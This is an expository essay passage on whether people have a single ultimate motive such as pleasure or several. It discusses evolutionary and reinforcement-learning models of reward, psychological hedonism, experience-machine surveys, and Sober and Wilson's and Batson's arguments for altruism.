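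Rayo and Becker prove that the best happiness function approaches a single step of this kind as the smallest difference she can detect shrinks towards zero. The step is at the result she would expect if she chose as well as possible, so it has to move when conditions change. If this year's harvest is a good guide to next year's, she will compare next year's with it, and a permanent improvement will soon stop making her happier. If she and her neighbours share the same weather, their harvests show how much of her success was luck, so she will compare herself with them. The model also implies that she gets used to a neighbour's wealth, so a neighbour who has always been richer bothers her less than one who has just overtaken her.

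Rayo and Becker's agent has shifting standards because her perception is limited. Separate likings arise when an agent doesn't know what causes what, but this agent needs no special taste for climbing trees, because she knows what climbing them will get her.

The model assumes a single output, so it is not evidence that humans have one terminal value. That output, fruit in the example, stands for all the tangible goals that favoured reproduction, and the authors list wealth, health, sex and the well-being of friends and kin. They combine these into one quantity before the analysis begins, without asking how much health is worth a friend's well-being. If they had started with separate quantities, they would have had to explain such trade-offs.

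On the other hand, the agent has only one ultimate motive as Rayo and Becker describe her. They write that she may help a friend "precisely because it makes her feel happy today", which makes her a psychological hedonist. But this is an assumption about what the numbers stand for. The proof would be the same if they measured how strongly she wanted her friend to do well.

Robson and Robalino distinguish three things an economist might mean by "utility": a device for describing choices, the brain activity that causes them, or felt pleasure. They advocate the second and are more tentative about the third. Models of selection require only something that ranks options and guides behaviour, so they can't show whether utility in humans is pleasure or one of the other two.

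### Learners in a simulated world

Computer scientists have studied the same question by simulation. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, and somebody has to specify how that reward is calculated. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto treated the reward as something evolution selects. They defined fitness separately from reward, tested many reward functions on learners in small grid worlds, and looked for the one whose learners ended up fittest.

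In one of these worlds, a six-by-six grid, food and water were in different places, and a thirsty learner couldn't eat. A learner's fitness was the number of time steps in which it was not hungry. Thirst had no direct effect on fitness, but the search still favoured rewards that depended on both hunger and thirst. A learner rewarded only for not being hungry can in principle work out that drinking allows it to eat, but it goes hungry while it learns this.

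Another world had boxes that the learner could open. In one version, the boxes contained food only in the second half of the learner's life. The best rewards encouraged it to open boxes from the start, so it was already good at opening them when the food arrived. An observer who watched only the first half would have said that the learner liked opening boxes for its own sake, and its reward did work that way.

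These learners are limited in another way, because they start without a model of the world and have only one lifetime in which to learn. In one respect, the experiments support the verbal argument more strongly than the equations do, because nobody had to assume which intermediate goods would be worth rewarding. However, the researchers did choose the features that a reward could depend on, so the search could pick out thirst only because they had included it. Each reward function also took thirst and hunger as inputs but produced a single number at each step, and the learner tried to maximise the total.

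Zack Dulberg and colleagues (2023), in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, asked whether it is better to keep needs separate for longer before combining them. Their agents moved around a grid to find resources, trying to keep several bodily quantities, such as stores of food and water, near target levels. One kind of agent had a single learning system, which received one combined measure of how well the agent was meeting all its needs. The other kind had a separate learning system, or module, for each need. Each module learned how good every action would be for its own need, and the agent took the action with the highest total value across the modules.

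The modular agents did better overall. They coped better when the resources moved, and adding more needs harmed them less. They also explored without being specially instructed to. Ordinary learners often have to act at random some of the time, or they would settle on the first thing that works. In a modular agent, a module whose need was unmet could pull the agent away from what the other modules had learned to prefer and take it to places it would not otherwise have visited.

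Dulberg and colleagues did not simulate selection, so their result is about what would help an animal, and any conclusion about what evolved is our own inference. The result also depends on the unified agent they used for comparison, since a unified agent that explored better might perform as well. An animal's brain may not resemble either design.

Of all these models, the modular agent comes closest to having several drives. Its water module learns only about water, and would still value a river however much food the agent had. The agent can take only one step at a time, so the modules' values have to be combined, and this design adds them to determine which way the agent moves. But no module values water as a means to food, or food as a means to a higher sum, and the agent has no further module with the goal of making the sum large.

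## Is pleasure the only thing people want for its own sake?

Psychological hedonists hold that people's only ultimate motives are to gain pleasure and avoid pain, and that people want everything else, including friends, knowledge and the good of their children, as a means to those ends. On this view, a parent who gets up for a crying baby wants the baby to settle only because she believes she will feel better when it does. Gaining pleasure and avoiding pain are strictly two motives, but hedonists usually treat pleasure and pain as opposite ends of one scale.

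"Pleasure" here covers all joy and gladness, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), so the satisfaction of finishing a proof counts as well as the taste of sugar. The pleasure also has to be one's own, so a mother who ultimately wants her son to be happy is not a psychological hedonist.

Pluralists can agree that people want pleasure for its own sake and usually enjoy getting what they want. They claim only that people also want other things for their own sake.

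### Money, virtue and the warm glow

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that nature has placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which determine both what we do and what we ought to do. Psychological hedonism is only the claim about what we do. It was a common assumption in nineteenth-century psychology, economics and philosophy, but most twentieth-century psychologists and philosophers rejected it.

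In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill grants that some people want money or virtue for its own sake, which seems to contradict his view that happiness is the only thing people want in this way. He argues that people at first want money only for what it buys, but after long associating it with the pleasures it buys, they come to want it for itself, often more than they want to spend it. He thinks people can come to love virtue in the same way. He concludes that these people still want only happiness, because money or virtue has become part of their happiness.

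Calling the miser's gold "part" of his happiness can mean two things. He may want the pleasure of knowing that he is rich, which is consistent with hedonism because the gold is only a means. Or he may want the gold itself, in which case he has a second ultimate motive, even if we call the gold part of his happiness. Mill seems to favour the first reading, since he adds that people who want virtue for itself do so because having it is pleasant or lacking it is painful. To test which reading fits the miser, we could offer him a lifetime of good dinners in exchange for his gold, along with a drug that keeps him believing the gold is in his cellar. He should accept if he wants only pleasure. If he refuses, Mill has explained how a desire that began as a means to pleasure became an ultimate one, which pluralists also want to explain.

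Hedonism also seems plausible because we can redescribe almost any motive as a wish to feel good. If a woman gives money to a stranger, a hedonist can say she wanted to enjoy giving or, if she didn't enjoy it, that she wanted to avoid feeling guilty. This reasoning has the same flaw as inferring people's pleasure from their choices, because no act could count against hedonism.

Redescriptions like these may also be wrong about what a feeling explains. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, discusses a heroin addict who can get heroin only by helping people. The addict is clearly no altruist. Sober and Wilson, who invented the case, think that someone who helps others for the good feeling is no different. Brunero disagrees, and compares two people who want their fathers to be healthy. Alice wants this because her father's health will make her mother happy.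 Barry simply wants it, and wanting it gives him a warm feeling. Alice's belief about what her father's health will lead to guides her, just as the addict's belief about heroin guides him. Barry need not have any such belief. His wanting produces the warm feeling, and his father's health would not produce it if he didn't care.

So to show that Barry wants his father's health as a means to feeling good, we would have to show that he would stop wanting it if he expected no good feeling. The fact that he feels good isn't enough. Some people may be like that, but a hedonist has to show that everyone would stop wanting such things without the expected feeling.

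### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler had used a similar idea against hedonism in his sermons of 1726. He argued that swallowing food pleases a man, and swallowing a stone doesn't, because he has an appetite for food and none for stones. Pleasure, he thought, comes from getting something that suits an appetite we already have. People must therefore desire particular things, such as food or the welfare of a friend, and these desires can't all be for pleasure, since without them there would be no pleasure to desire.

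Some pleasures don't work like this. A person can enjoy the scent of a neighbour's roses without having wanted to smell anything, and can be in a good mood that isn't about anything in particular.

Even when pleasure depends on a desire for something else, people may want that thing as a means to pleasure. Suppose a man remembers enjoying fresh bread. He wants that pleasure again, believes that bread will provide it, and so comes to want bread. His pleasure in eating comes after his desire for bread, as Butler says, but his desire for *pleasure* came before it. Butler has shown that pleasure often requires a desire for something else, but not that people want that other thing for its own sake.

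A defender of Butler could reply that when a newborn baby first sucks, it hasn't yet learned that milk is pleasant, so it can't be sucking to get the pleasure. But a hedonist can accept this too. She can say that the baby has a drive to suck, and that evolution has made milk pleasant to it, without saying that it has an ultimate desire for milk. On her account, the baby only later comes to want things in order to enjoy them.

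Butler's objection is harder for the hedonist to answer when the pleasure depends on caring about someone. A father is delighted that his daughter has passed her exams, but the news would not delight him if he were indifferent to her future. The hedonist has to say that the father has learned that her success pleases him, and wants her to succeed for that reason. This is possible, but it would mean that he should be just as satisfied with a false report, as long as he never finds out.

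### Would you plug in?

Robert Nozick turned this kind of test into a thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, but it would seem that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would not know you were in a machine. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life, and expected most people to refuse.

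He was right about most of the students Dan Weijers surveyed. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers reports that 66 of 79 (84%) chose reality. Philosophers have mostly used such refusals to argue against hedonism about *well-being*, the view that only pleasure makes a life go better for the person living it. But the refusals also matter for psychological hedonism because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, these people prefer the option with less pleasure.

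Weijers classified 34% of those who refused the machine as rejecting part of the story. For example, some worried that the machine might break down, although it was supposed to work perfectly. Someone who refuses for that reason may be a hedonist who expects less pleasure from the machine than Nozick promised.

Others wrote that they had responsibilities, and one philosopher in a study by Guido Löhr said they could not ignore their husband and son. Researchers treat these answers as distortions because Nozick's question is about what is good for *you*. They are right if the question is about well-being, but such answers are valid if we want to know what people ultimately want. A person who gives up a lifetime of pleasure for her family appears to want something besides her own pleasure. Her reason isn't that she would miss them, since in the machine she would believe she was with them.

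### How much is status quo bias?

People often prefer things to stay as they are for no good reason, which psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested whether this bias could explain refusals to plug into an experience machine by reversing the story. He told undergraduates that they had been living in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to be unplugged. Each version of the story went to 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of those told nothing about their real lives wanted to leave, compared with 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

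The prison version shows only that people care about how pleasant their lives are, which nobody disputes. But in the Monaco version, those who stayed in the machine gave up a life that was real and probably more enjoyable, so neither a love of pleasure nor a love of reality explains their choice. De Brigard thinks they were attached to the life they knew, whether or not it was real. De Brigard (2025) later adds, in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, that aversion to risk may also affect people's answers.

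But De Brigard did not give any of his students Nozick's original story, so we can't measure the effect of reversing the story. His version also doesn't remove status quo bias, because the status quo is now life in the machine.

Weijers tried to remove it by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences. Boris must now choose the machine or reality for good, and will not remember choosing. Weijers asked students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and friends and say which choice would be best for Boris himself. Of 77 students, 54.5% chose the machine, compared with 16% of those who read Nozick's story.

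In the workshop slides *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 12 of these roughly 40 percentage points to the even split in Boris's past, which makes neither option the status quo. He attributes another 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 16 to removing other irrelevant factors. In an earlier run of the experiment, the even split also made a difference of about 12 points, which just missed statistical significance. So status quo bias explains perhaps 12 of the 40 points, or up to 24 if people are less biased when they choose for strangers.

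Even some of that may not be bias, since wanting to keep one's friends is an ordinary reason to stay. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's students would have lost everyone they knew by leaving the machine. Weijers tested this with Americans he recruited online. He offered 140 of them a machine that would give them experiences with enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 42% thought they should accept. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of contact either way. Of these, 68% thought they should accept.

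The machine offered both groups the same experiences, but the second group was told that the real people would be gone even if they stayed outside. This reduced refusals from 58% to 32%. Many of those who refuse seem to want to be with particular people rather than with better copies of them. A hedonist could reply that reality had also become less pleasant for the second group, because it would be lonely. But most of the first group had refused a machine that was vastly more enjoyable than their ordinary lives.

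Offering a pill instead of the machine has a similar effect to removing the family. In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29% of participants would enter the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them great pleasure without changing how they perceived the world. We should expect roughly this result if people want both pleasure and contact with the world around them, though some may also prefer the pill because it is more familiar than a tank.

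### Two equally happy lives

Most people choose the machine for Boris, but they may still value reality. The machine in Weijers's story is far more enjoyable than real life, and they may value pleasure more than reality. To find out whether they value reality too, we have to keep pleasure fixed, as with the two women who had the same utility function.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, did this by changing the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life. Half of his best experiences had come from the machine and half from reality, and he had to start a new life whichever he chose. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

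Rowland did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good. This is a less serious mistake than the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, because participants had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. If most had thought the lives equally good, we would also expect about half of them to pick the machine.

A better objection is that Boris lost nothing by living in reality. Someone who was 99% sure that only pleasure matters might still choose the real life, in case she was wrong. We therefore can't tell from Rowland's result how much people care about reality. Caring about reality at all for its own sake would be enough to refute psychological hedonism, but participants were judging what was best for a stranger, not what they wanted themselves.

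What people think is good for someone can differ from what they want for themselves. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that when people judge whether someone is "happy", "doing well" or has a "good life", they pay far more attention to the person's state of mind than to outside conditions. Löhr notes in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that some people who refuse the machine would advise a stranger to enter it. They may be biased, or they may think the machine is good for whoever enters it but want something else for themselves.

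### Refusing what one would enjoy

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a conversation with the futurist Gregory Stock, who predicted that pills would one day replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were possible but said he would not take them. Stock answered that they would be so much fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky accepted that this might be true, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one. He wants to make discoveries, and a pill would only give him the feeling of having made one.

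One reply is that people are poor judges of what they would like, so someone who refuses the pill or the machine may still enjoy it if they try it. This is probably true, but it doesn't help the psychological hedonist. Yudkowsky already expects to enjoy the pill and refuses it anyway, so his expectation of pleasure can't be what determines his choice. The reply would be more useful to someone who thinks that what we enjoy, rather than what we want, shows what is good for us.

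A hedonist could say instead that Yudkowsky finds the *thought* of taking the pill unpleasant. People put off going to the dentist for the same sort of reason, even when they know they will suffer more later. Matthew Silverstein (2000) argues that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality.

Hedonism can mean that we pursue the pleasure we expect to have in the future, or that we pursue whatever it pleases us to think about now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Justin Gosling the suggestion that hedonism stays attractive because people switch between versions like these. Yudkowsky's refusal is evidence against the first version. The second is compatible with his refusal, but it doesn't imply that pleasure is our only ultimate motive. If enjoying the thought of her friend's recovery leads a woman to want it,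 she still wants it for its own sake. The pleasure explains how she came to want it. For the hedonist to be right, she would have to want the recovery only in order to keep having the pleasant thought, and she could do that more easily by avoiding news from the hospital.

### Wanting without liking

Both theories assume that pleasure and wanting go together. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats pressed a lever again and again to send an electric current into certain parts of their brains. Many scientists concluded that the current felt good.

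The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that wanting and liking depend on partly separate systems in the brain. In an experiment with Elliot Valenstein (1991), he studied rats that ate eagerly when an electrode stimulated the hypothalamus. If the current made them eat by making food taste better, they should also have shown more enjoyment. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so the researchers put solutions into the rats' mouths and watched their faces. The current did not make the rats react more positively to sugar, and if anything they showed more signs of dislike, so it made them want food more without making them like it more.

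Facial reactions are an indirect measure of pleasure, and rats can't report what they feel. But some drug addicts describe something similar when they say they crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

This is strong evidence against the view that we are drawn to things only as much as we enjoy them. It also means we can't measure how much pleasure something gives a person by how hard she works for it, as a hedonist might have hoped.

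It is a weaker objection to a hedonism that is only about ultimate motives. What Berridge calls "wanting" is closer to a drive than to an ultimate motive. A hedonist can accept that cravings sometimes move us without any prospect of pleasure and still hold that when we deliberate, we choose for the sake of pleasure. She could add that the addict takes the drug to stop the unpleasant craving. But then she has to say that every craving is unpleasant enough to explain what people do about it, and many urges, such as the urge to reach for another crisp while reading, are barely felt.

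### Is pleasure one thing?

Even if people wanted only pleasure, a monist would have to show that the pleasure of a hot bath and the pleasure of a proof are the same thing. Henry Sidgwick looked for a feeling that all his pleasures had in common and couldn't find one. He concluded that experiences are pleasures because they are desirable in themselves, and that the person having them can tell this at the time.

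If Sidgwick is right, a hedonist can't explain why we want such different experiences by saying that they all contain the same feeling. The claim that people ultimately want only pleasure then means roughly that they ultimately want only experiences they find desirable in themselves. The claim is still substantive, because it rules out wanting real friends for their own sake rather than for the experience of having them. But someone who wants a bath for its warmth and a proof for its clarity could have two ultimate desires, both for experiences.

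Fred Feldman's solution is to treat pleasure as an attitude rather than a feeling. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes his example of Stoicus, a philosopher who wants peace and quiet for their own sake. Stoicus gets them and is satisfied with his life, though he has no sensory pleasures. On Feldman's account, he can take pleasure in his quiet life without any special feeling. His account gives all pleasures something in common, but it makes Stoicus a poor example of someone who wants only pleasure, since he wants quiet and is pleased because he has it.

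There is also some evidence that pleasure is a single feeling. Gilbert Ryle pointed out that we can stop enjoying a taste that hasn't changed, as when the tenth chocolate is as sweet as the first but no longer nice. He took this to show that pleasure isn't a sensation like sweetness. But if the sweetness can remain without the pleasantness, the pleasantness is something extra, and baths and proofs might have it too. We also say that one experience gave us more pleasure than a quite different one, and we don't seem to mean only that we wanted it more. Sidgwick may have failed to find the common feeling because it is hard to attend to apart from the experiences it accompanies. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that research on emotion suggests pleasure may divide into several biological kinds, which often cause one another.

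## Does evolution make it likely that people care about others for their own sake?

A determined hedonist can usually explain why people refuse an imaginary pleasure machine without conceding that they want more than pleasure. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson instead argue from natural selection. They argue that a parent who wants her child to do well for the child's own sake would look after the child more reliably than one who wants only her own pleasure, so selection was more likely to produce the first kind of parent. If it did, psychological hedonism is false and people have at least two ultimate motives.

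### Altruism in genes and in motives

Biologists and moral philosophers use the word "altruism" for different things. *Evolutionary* (or biological) altruism is about effects on fitness, and *psychological* altruism is about motives. *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (Stich, 2006) points out that neither kind entails the other. A plant can be an evolutionary altruist, because biologists count almost anything an organism does as behaviour, but a plant has no desires. A parent who wants her child to be well for the child's own sake is typically only a psychological altruist. A soldier who dies to save unrelated comrades, hoping only for glory, lowers his own fitness and raises theirs, but his motive is selfish.

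Whether an act counts as evolutionary altruism depends on its effect on fitness, not on the person's motives, and some acts count on one measure of fitness but not on another. A woman who helps her sister raise three extra children, and has one fewer of her own, has fewer descendants. She is therefore an evolutionary altruist by Sober and Wilson's definition, which uses individual fitness, but not by Stich's, which uses inclusive fitness.

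Genes for self-sacrifice tend to disappear because their carriers leave fewer offspring. Biologists disagree about how often evolutionary altruism has evolved anyway. Sober and Wilson take a side in the first half of their book, but their argument about motives doesn't depend on that dispute, because they chose to discuss parental care, which usually benefits the parent's own genes.

Sober and Wilson argue against psychological egoism, the view that all our ultimate desires are for our own benefit. Hedonism is one version, but others allow ultimate desires for wealth, power, prestige and survival. An egoist can therefore be a pluralist about motives, and people could want more than one thing even if Sober and Wilson were wrong about altruism. Some ultimate desires may also be neither egoistic nor altruistic. *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (May 2011)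 gives the example of an ultimate desire to snap one's fingers from time to time. Such a desire would refute hedonism without showing that anyone cares about others.

### Three designs for a parent

Sober and Wilson consider three ways in which selection could have made parents want their children to do well. A hedonist parent ultimately wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, but she feels good when her child does well and bad when it does badly. An altruist parent ultimately wants her child to do well. A pluralist parent has both ultimate desires. Human parents plainly care about their own comfort to some extent, so pluralism is the serious alternative to hedonism.

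Selection can spread a design only if it is *available*, meaning that some individuals already have it. Among available designs, selection should favor a *reliable* one, because parents who fail to help their children may never have grandchildren. It should also favor one that uses little energy, because energy used for one mechanism can't go into another.

Sober and Wilson think that altruism would have been as available to evolution as hedonism and would have required no more resources. A hedonist parent must already be able to believe that her child is in trouble, or she couldn't feel bad about it. She must also be able to reason from what she wants to what she should do. Sesardic (1999), in *Altruism*, a review of their book, reports their view that an altruist would need no mental resources that a hedonist lacks. An altruistic parent only has to want her child to be well, which the hedonist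 already has feelings about.

This is plausible but not certain. If early animals already learned from rewards, as Yudkowsky supposes, then making a healthy infant rewarding might have been a smaller change than adding a new kind of desire. Nobody knows how many mutations either change would have taken, so the argument depends mostly on reliability.

### When the feeling doesn't come

Sober and Wilson only sketch how a hedonist parent would reason, so Stich works out two versions. In *future pain hedonism*, a parent hears her baby crying, believes it needs help, and believes she will feel bad later if she doesn't give it. Because she wants to avoid pain, she comes to want to help. In *current pain hedonism*, the crying already distresses her, and she believes helping will end the distress. The second version requires more psychological mechanisms, because the parent has to know that she is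 distressed, and why, before she can work out how to end the distress.

Sober and Wilson argue that a mother who cares only about her own pleasure and pain will sometimes fail to help her baby, because believing that the baby needs help won't always distress her. Her feelings must also be strong enough that she gets more pleasure from a thriving child than from chocolate ice cream or a massage, and they think that getting the amounts right may take "tricky engineering". An altruistic mother who believes that her baby needs help can act without waiting for a feeling.

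Stich replies that selection has solved problems like this before. Fear works only if a tiger on the path frightens us much more than the thought of stubbing a toe as we run. Selection could in principle have given us an ultimate desire to protect ourselves whenever we believe we are in danger, without any fear. It gave us fear instead, so we can't assume that it left feelings out of parental care. Stich also credits Edouard Machery with noting that altruism has to be carefully calibrated too, since an altruist has other ultimate desires, and her desire to help her child must usually be the strongest. And the future pain parent doesn't have to feel anything at the time, because she acts on what she expects to feel.

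The comparison with fear shows that selection often puts a feeling between a belief and an action, but not that people act in order to change the feeling. Someone who runs from a tiger wants to get away from the tiger, and she would keep running even if we offered her a fast-acting tranquilliser. Likewise, a parent might want to help her baby because she feels distress, but not in order to end the distress.

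### Is a second route worth having?

A pluralist parent has two routes from believing that her child needs help to helping it, so when one route fails, the other may still work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one route leads her to help on 90% of the occasions when she should, and the other on 80%. If the routes fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.98$$

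The second route cuts her failures from one in ten to one in fifty.

The gain depends on how the second route performs when the first one fails. If it works on a fraction *s* of those occasions, she helps with probability

$$0.9 + 0.1s$$

If the two routes fail independently, *s* is 0.8. But the second route could work on 80% of all occasions and still never work when the first fails. Then *s* is 0, and she helps 90% of the time, as she would with the first route alone.

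Sober and Wilson assume only that the two routes are at least somewhat independent. But both start from the belief that the child needs help, so a parent who sleeps through the crying will fail by either route, as will a parent who is wrong about what would help. The second route protects the child only against later failures, such as a parent not feeling distress at the child's need.

Backups also have costs. Stich notes that human engineers often build crucial systems without them, as the Columbia space shuttle disaster showed, and that people with damaged hearts or livers know that selection does the same. With the numbers above and independent routes, the second route pays only if

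$$0.08 \times L > c$$

where *L* is the fitness that a parent loses when she fails to help and *c* is the cost of the route per occasion. Stich's complaint is that Sober and Wilson give no reason to think that the benefit exceeds the cost.

Even if it does, two routes don't require two ultimate motives, because a hedonist could have both routes Stich describes. If the crying left her unmoved one night, she might still get up because she expected to feel guilty in the morning. She would have some of the pluralist's protection, but her only ultimate motive would still be her own pleasure and pain.

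### A parent who learns that helping doesn't pay

Stich finds another of Sober and Wilson's arguments much harder to answer. A hedonist parent helps her child because she believes that helping will make her feel better, and this belief can change with the evidence. If she gets up every night for a month and still feels wretched, she may decide that helping doesn't make her feel better, and then she will want to help less. Sober and Wilson conclude that her desire to help would last only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion".

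Stich points out that a hedonist who helps her child and feels no better first has to work out why. If she offered milk to a baby that was cold, she should conclude that milk was the wrong help, not that helping won't make her feel better. But he agrees that she could lose her belief that helping makes her feel better, either through misleading evidence or by accepting a bad theory, such as that guilt always fades overnight. She would then look after her child only by accident, whereas an altruist doesn't need that belief to want to help.

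He answers that the link between helping and feeling better need not be a belief. We can gain or lose a belief by reasoning from almost any of our other beliefs. But the mind also seems to contain states that work like beliefs in some inferences and yet hardly respond to anything else we think. Stich calls these states *sub-doxastic*. The standard example is the rules of grammar in Noam Chomsky's theory. A speaker can be badly wrong about the rules that govern her speech and still speak in the same way. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke similarly think that children are born with assumptions about physical objects, and that these assumptions still affect how they perform in experiments after they have learned a theory that contradicts them.

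Suppose that "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad" is a state of this kind. It combines with a parent's desire to avoid pain to produce a desire to help, just as a belief would, but it persists however many bad nights she has. She still wants to help only as a means of avoiding pain, so Stich counts her as a hedonist. She also helps as reliably as an altruist would, so selection couldn't have favored altruists for their reliability. Stich doesn't claim that real parents are like this, only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled it out.

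The parent with the fixed state may not really be a hedonist. Her desire to help depends causally on her desire to avoid pain, which makes it instrumental on Stich's account of practical reasoning. But it doesn't behave like the desire to drive to the chocolate shop, which ended with the news that there was no chocolate. A later article, *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (Stich 2016), suggests a different standard. If someone wants others to do well, and doesn't now believe that this will satisfy any other desire she has, Stich writes that both sides would agree her desire is ultimate. By that standard the parent may well be an altruist, since her fixed state isn't a belief. Stich was discussing people who have lost a belief they once had, though, and he might not accept this consequence.

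The two parents would still differ in one way. If both stopped minding pain, only the altruist should still want to help. But few ancestral parents can have stopped minding pain, so selection would rarely have favoured one over the other because of this difference.

### Would selection take the long way round?

Brunero generalizes Stich's objection. He imagines a parent who follows the same rule as the altruist, to do whatever will most improve her children's welfare, but only because doing so brings warm feelings and prevents guilt. Selection acts on behaviour, so it would favour the two equally. Sober and Wilson could reply that the two parents would behave differently in some way that affects survival. But then psychologists should be able to observe the difference, and Sober and Wilson doubt that the usual psychological experiments can settle the question.

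Armin Schulz (2011) argues in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* that the evolutionary case for altruism is still compelling. He thinks that some of Stich's concerns rest on a confusion, and that the others are too weak to establish everything Stich concludes. But he too sees a difficulty in how egoistic minds can evolve. In the conference abstract *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, he describes it as an impasse that he is trying to resolve.

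The most useful suggestion for resolving this comes from Piccinini and Schulz. *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* argues that an ultimate desire to help others for their own sake is adaptive if the desire stays useful from one generation to the next, so that nobody needs to learn it. It argues that where animals can usefully learn to want to help, an ultimate desire to help others for the helper's own sake is adaptive instead. Robson and Robalino similarly describe selection shaping a forager's tastes while she learns where this year's berries are. Human infants have always needed food and protection, while which neighbours are worth helping varies much more. A direct desire for one's own child's welfare is therefore a good candidate for something selection would build in.

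We have some reason to doubt that parents have Stich's fixed state, which links helping to feeling better in a way no experience can alter. An advantage of acting for the sake of pleasure is that a parent can learn from experience what is worth doing. If the link is fixed, she loses that advantage and still has to go through the extra step of helping as a means to pleasure. This reason isn't decisive, because selection often keeps a roundabout design that works well enough, as it did with the backwards retina.

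John Lemos also thinks the evolutionary argument is too weak as it stands. He still rejects hedonism because he thinks the experience machine remains a good argument against it, despite objections from Sober and Wilson and from Silverstein. His position is reasonable. Selection makes it somewhat more likely that parents care about their children for the children's sake, but we can't say how much more likely without knowing what resources each design would have required and how easily it could have arisen.

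### Helping when one could leave

Psychologists have looked for altruism in people's behavior. C. Daniel Batson's *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that feeling empathy for someone in need makes people want to help for that person's sake. An egoist can reply that watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and that people help to stop feeling bad. To separate the two explanations, Batson gave people a way to stop watching that was easier than helping.

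In a 1981 experiment, he and his colleagues asked 44 female students to watch another student, "Elaine", who seemed to be receiving electric shocks. (She was an actor on videotape.) Elaine found the shocks very hard to bear, and the experimenter asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place. Half the participants knew that they had to watch only two of the ten rounds, so they could leave if they said no. The other half expected to watch all ten. To vary empathy, the researchers showed each participant a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very like her own or very unlike them. These percentages offered to take Elaine's place:

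| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike the participant | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like the participant | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed unlike them, most participants helped if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but most left if they could. We would expect this if they wanted to end their own discomfort. When Elaine seemed like them, most helped whether they could leave (91%) or not (82%). Each group had only 11 people, so the difference between those percentages is one person. But among those who could leave, 10 of the 11 who thought Elaine was like them offered to help, compared with 2 of the 11 who thought she was unlike them.

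Sober and Wilson accept that results like these count against simple forms of egoism. But they point out that a participant who leaves can still feel guilty afterwards, so she might help to avoid guilt or painful memories, or to enjoy having been kind. Batson replies that his experiments had already ruled out these egoistic explanations. Stich, who has examined this research at length with two colleagues, is not entirely convinced that Batson has excluded them all.

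Sesardic thinks that Sober and Wilson are too pessimistic about experiments and put too much faith in their own evolutionary argument. Some of the egoistic hypotheses that Batson tested were respectable, and nobody could have known in advance that they would fail. The evolutionary argument also uses much the same reasoning as Batson's experiments. In both, we predict that a hedonist will help less when helping isn't the best way for her to feel better. If a defender of hedonism can answer Batson by appealing to guilt, she can also answer Sober and Wilson by saying that guilt keeps parents helping when helping brings them no other reward.

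May argues that one of the strongest supposedly egoistic explanations Sober and Wilson give, which is about relieving one's own bad feelings, isn't egoistic. He classifies an ultimate desire by who has to benefit for it to be satisfied. For example, Milhouse wants to steal a kiss from Lisa and doesn't care how she feels about it, so his desire is egoistic even though it is partly about her. Nate wants to be the one who rescues a woman trapped under a car. That desire is altruistic because she has to benefit, although it is also partly about Nate. If a participant wants to feel better about Elaine, and only Elaine's actually being better off will satisfy that desire, then Elaine's welfare is part of what the participant ultimately wants. Egoists deny that anyone ultimately wants another person's welfare.

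This doesn't rule out that the participants who watched Elaine wanted only to avoid feeling guilty. Someone with that motive would be satisfied with a pill that prevented guilt, but the participants didn't have one.

### Altruism that people learn

Even if Batson's participants were altruists, selection may not have made everyone an altruist. Stich points out that all the participants were American and nearly all were students. Americans often differ psychologically from people elsewhere, so psychological altruism could be common in some cultures and rare in others, like skill at throwing an American football.

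Stich gives two examples of how people might acquire new ultimate desires. Tom starts running every day because he wants to make the Olympic team. Years after giving up on the team, he still wants to run, even though he doesn't believe it is a good way to get anything else. Emma obeys her community's moral rules as a child because she believes God would punish her if she didn't. She later stops believing this but still wants to obey some of the rules. Chandra Sripada has proposed that selection gave us a mechanism for acquiring ultimate desires to follow local norms, because norms help people coordinate. If local norms require people to help others, those who grow up with them would come to want to help for its own sake.

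Stich counts this as psychological altruism, but Emma may not be an altruist. She could want to obey a rule about visiting the sick without caring whether the sick get better. She would then have an ultimate motive that is neither pleasure nor concern for others.

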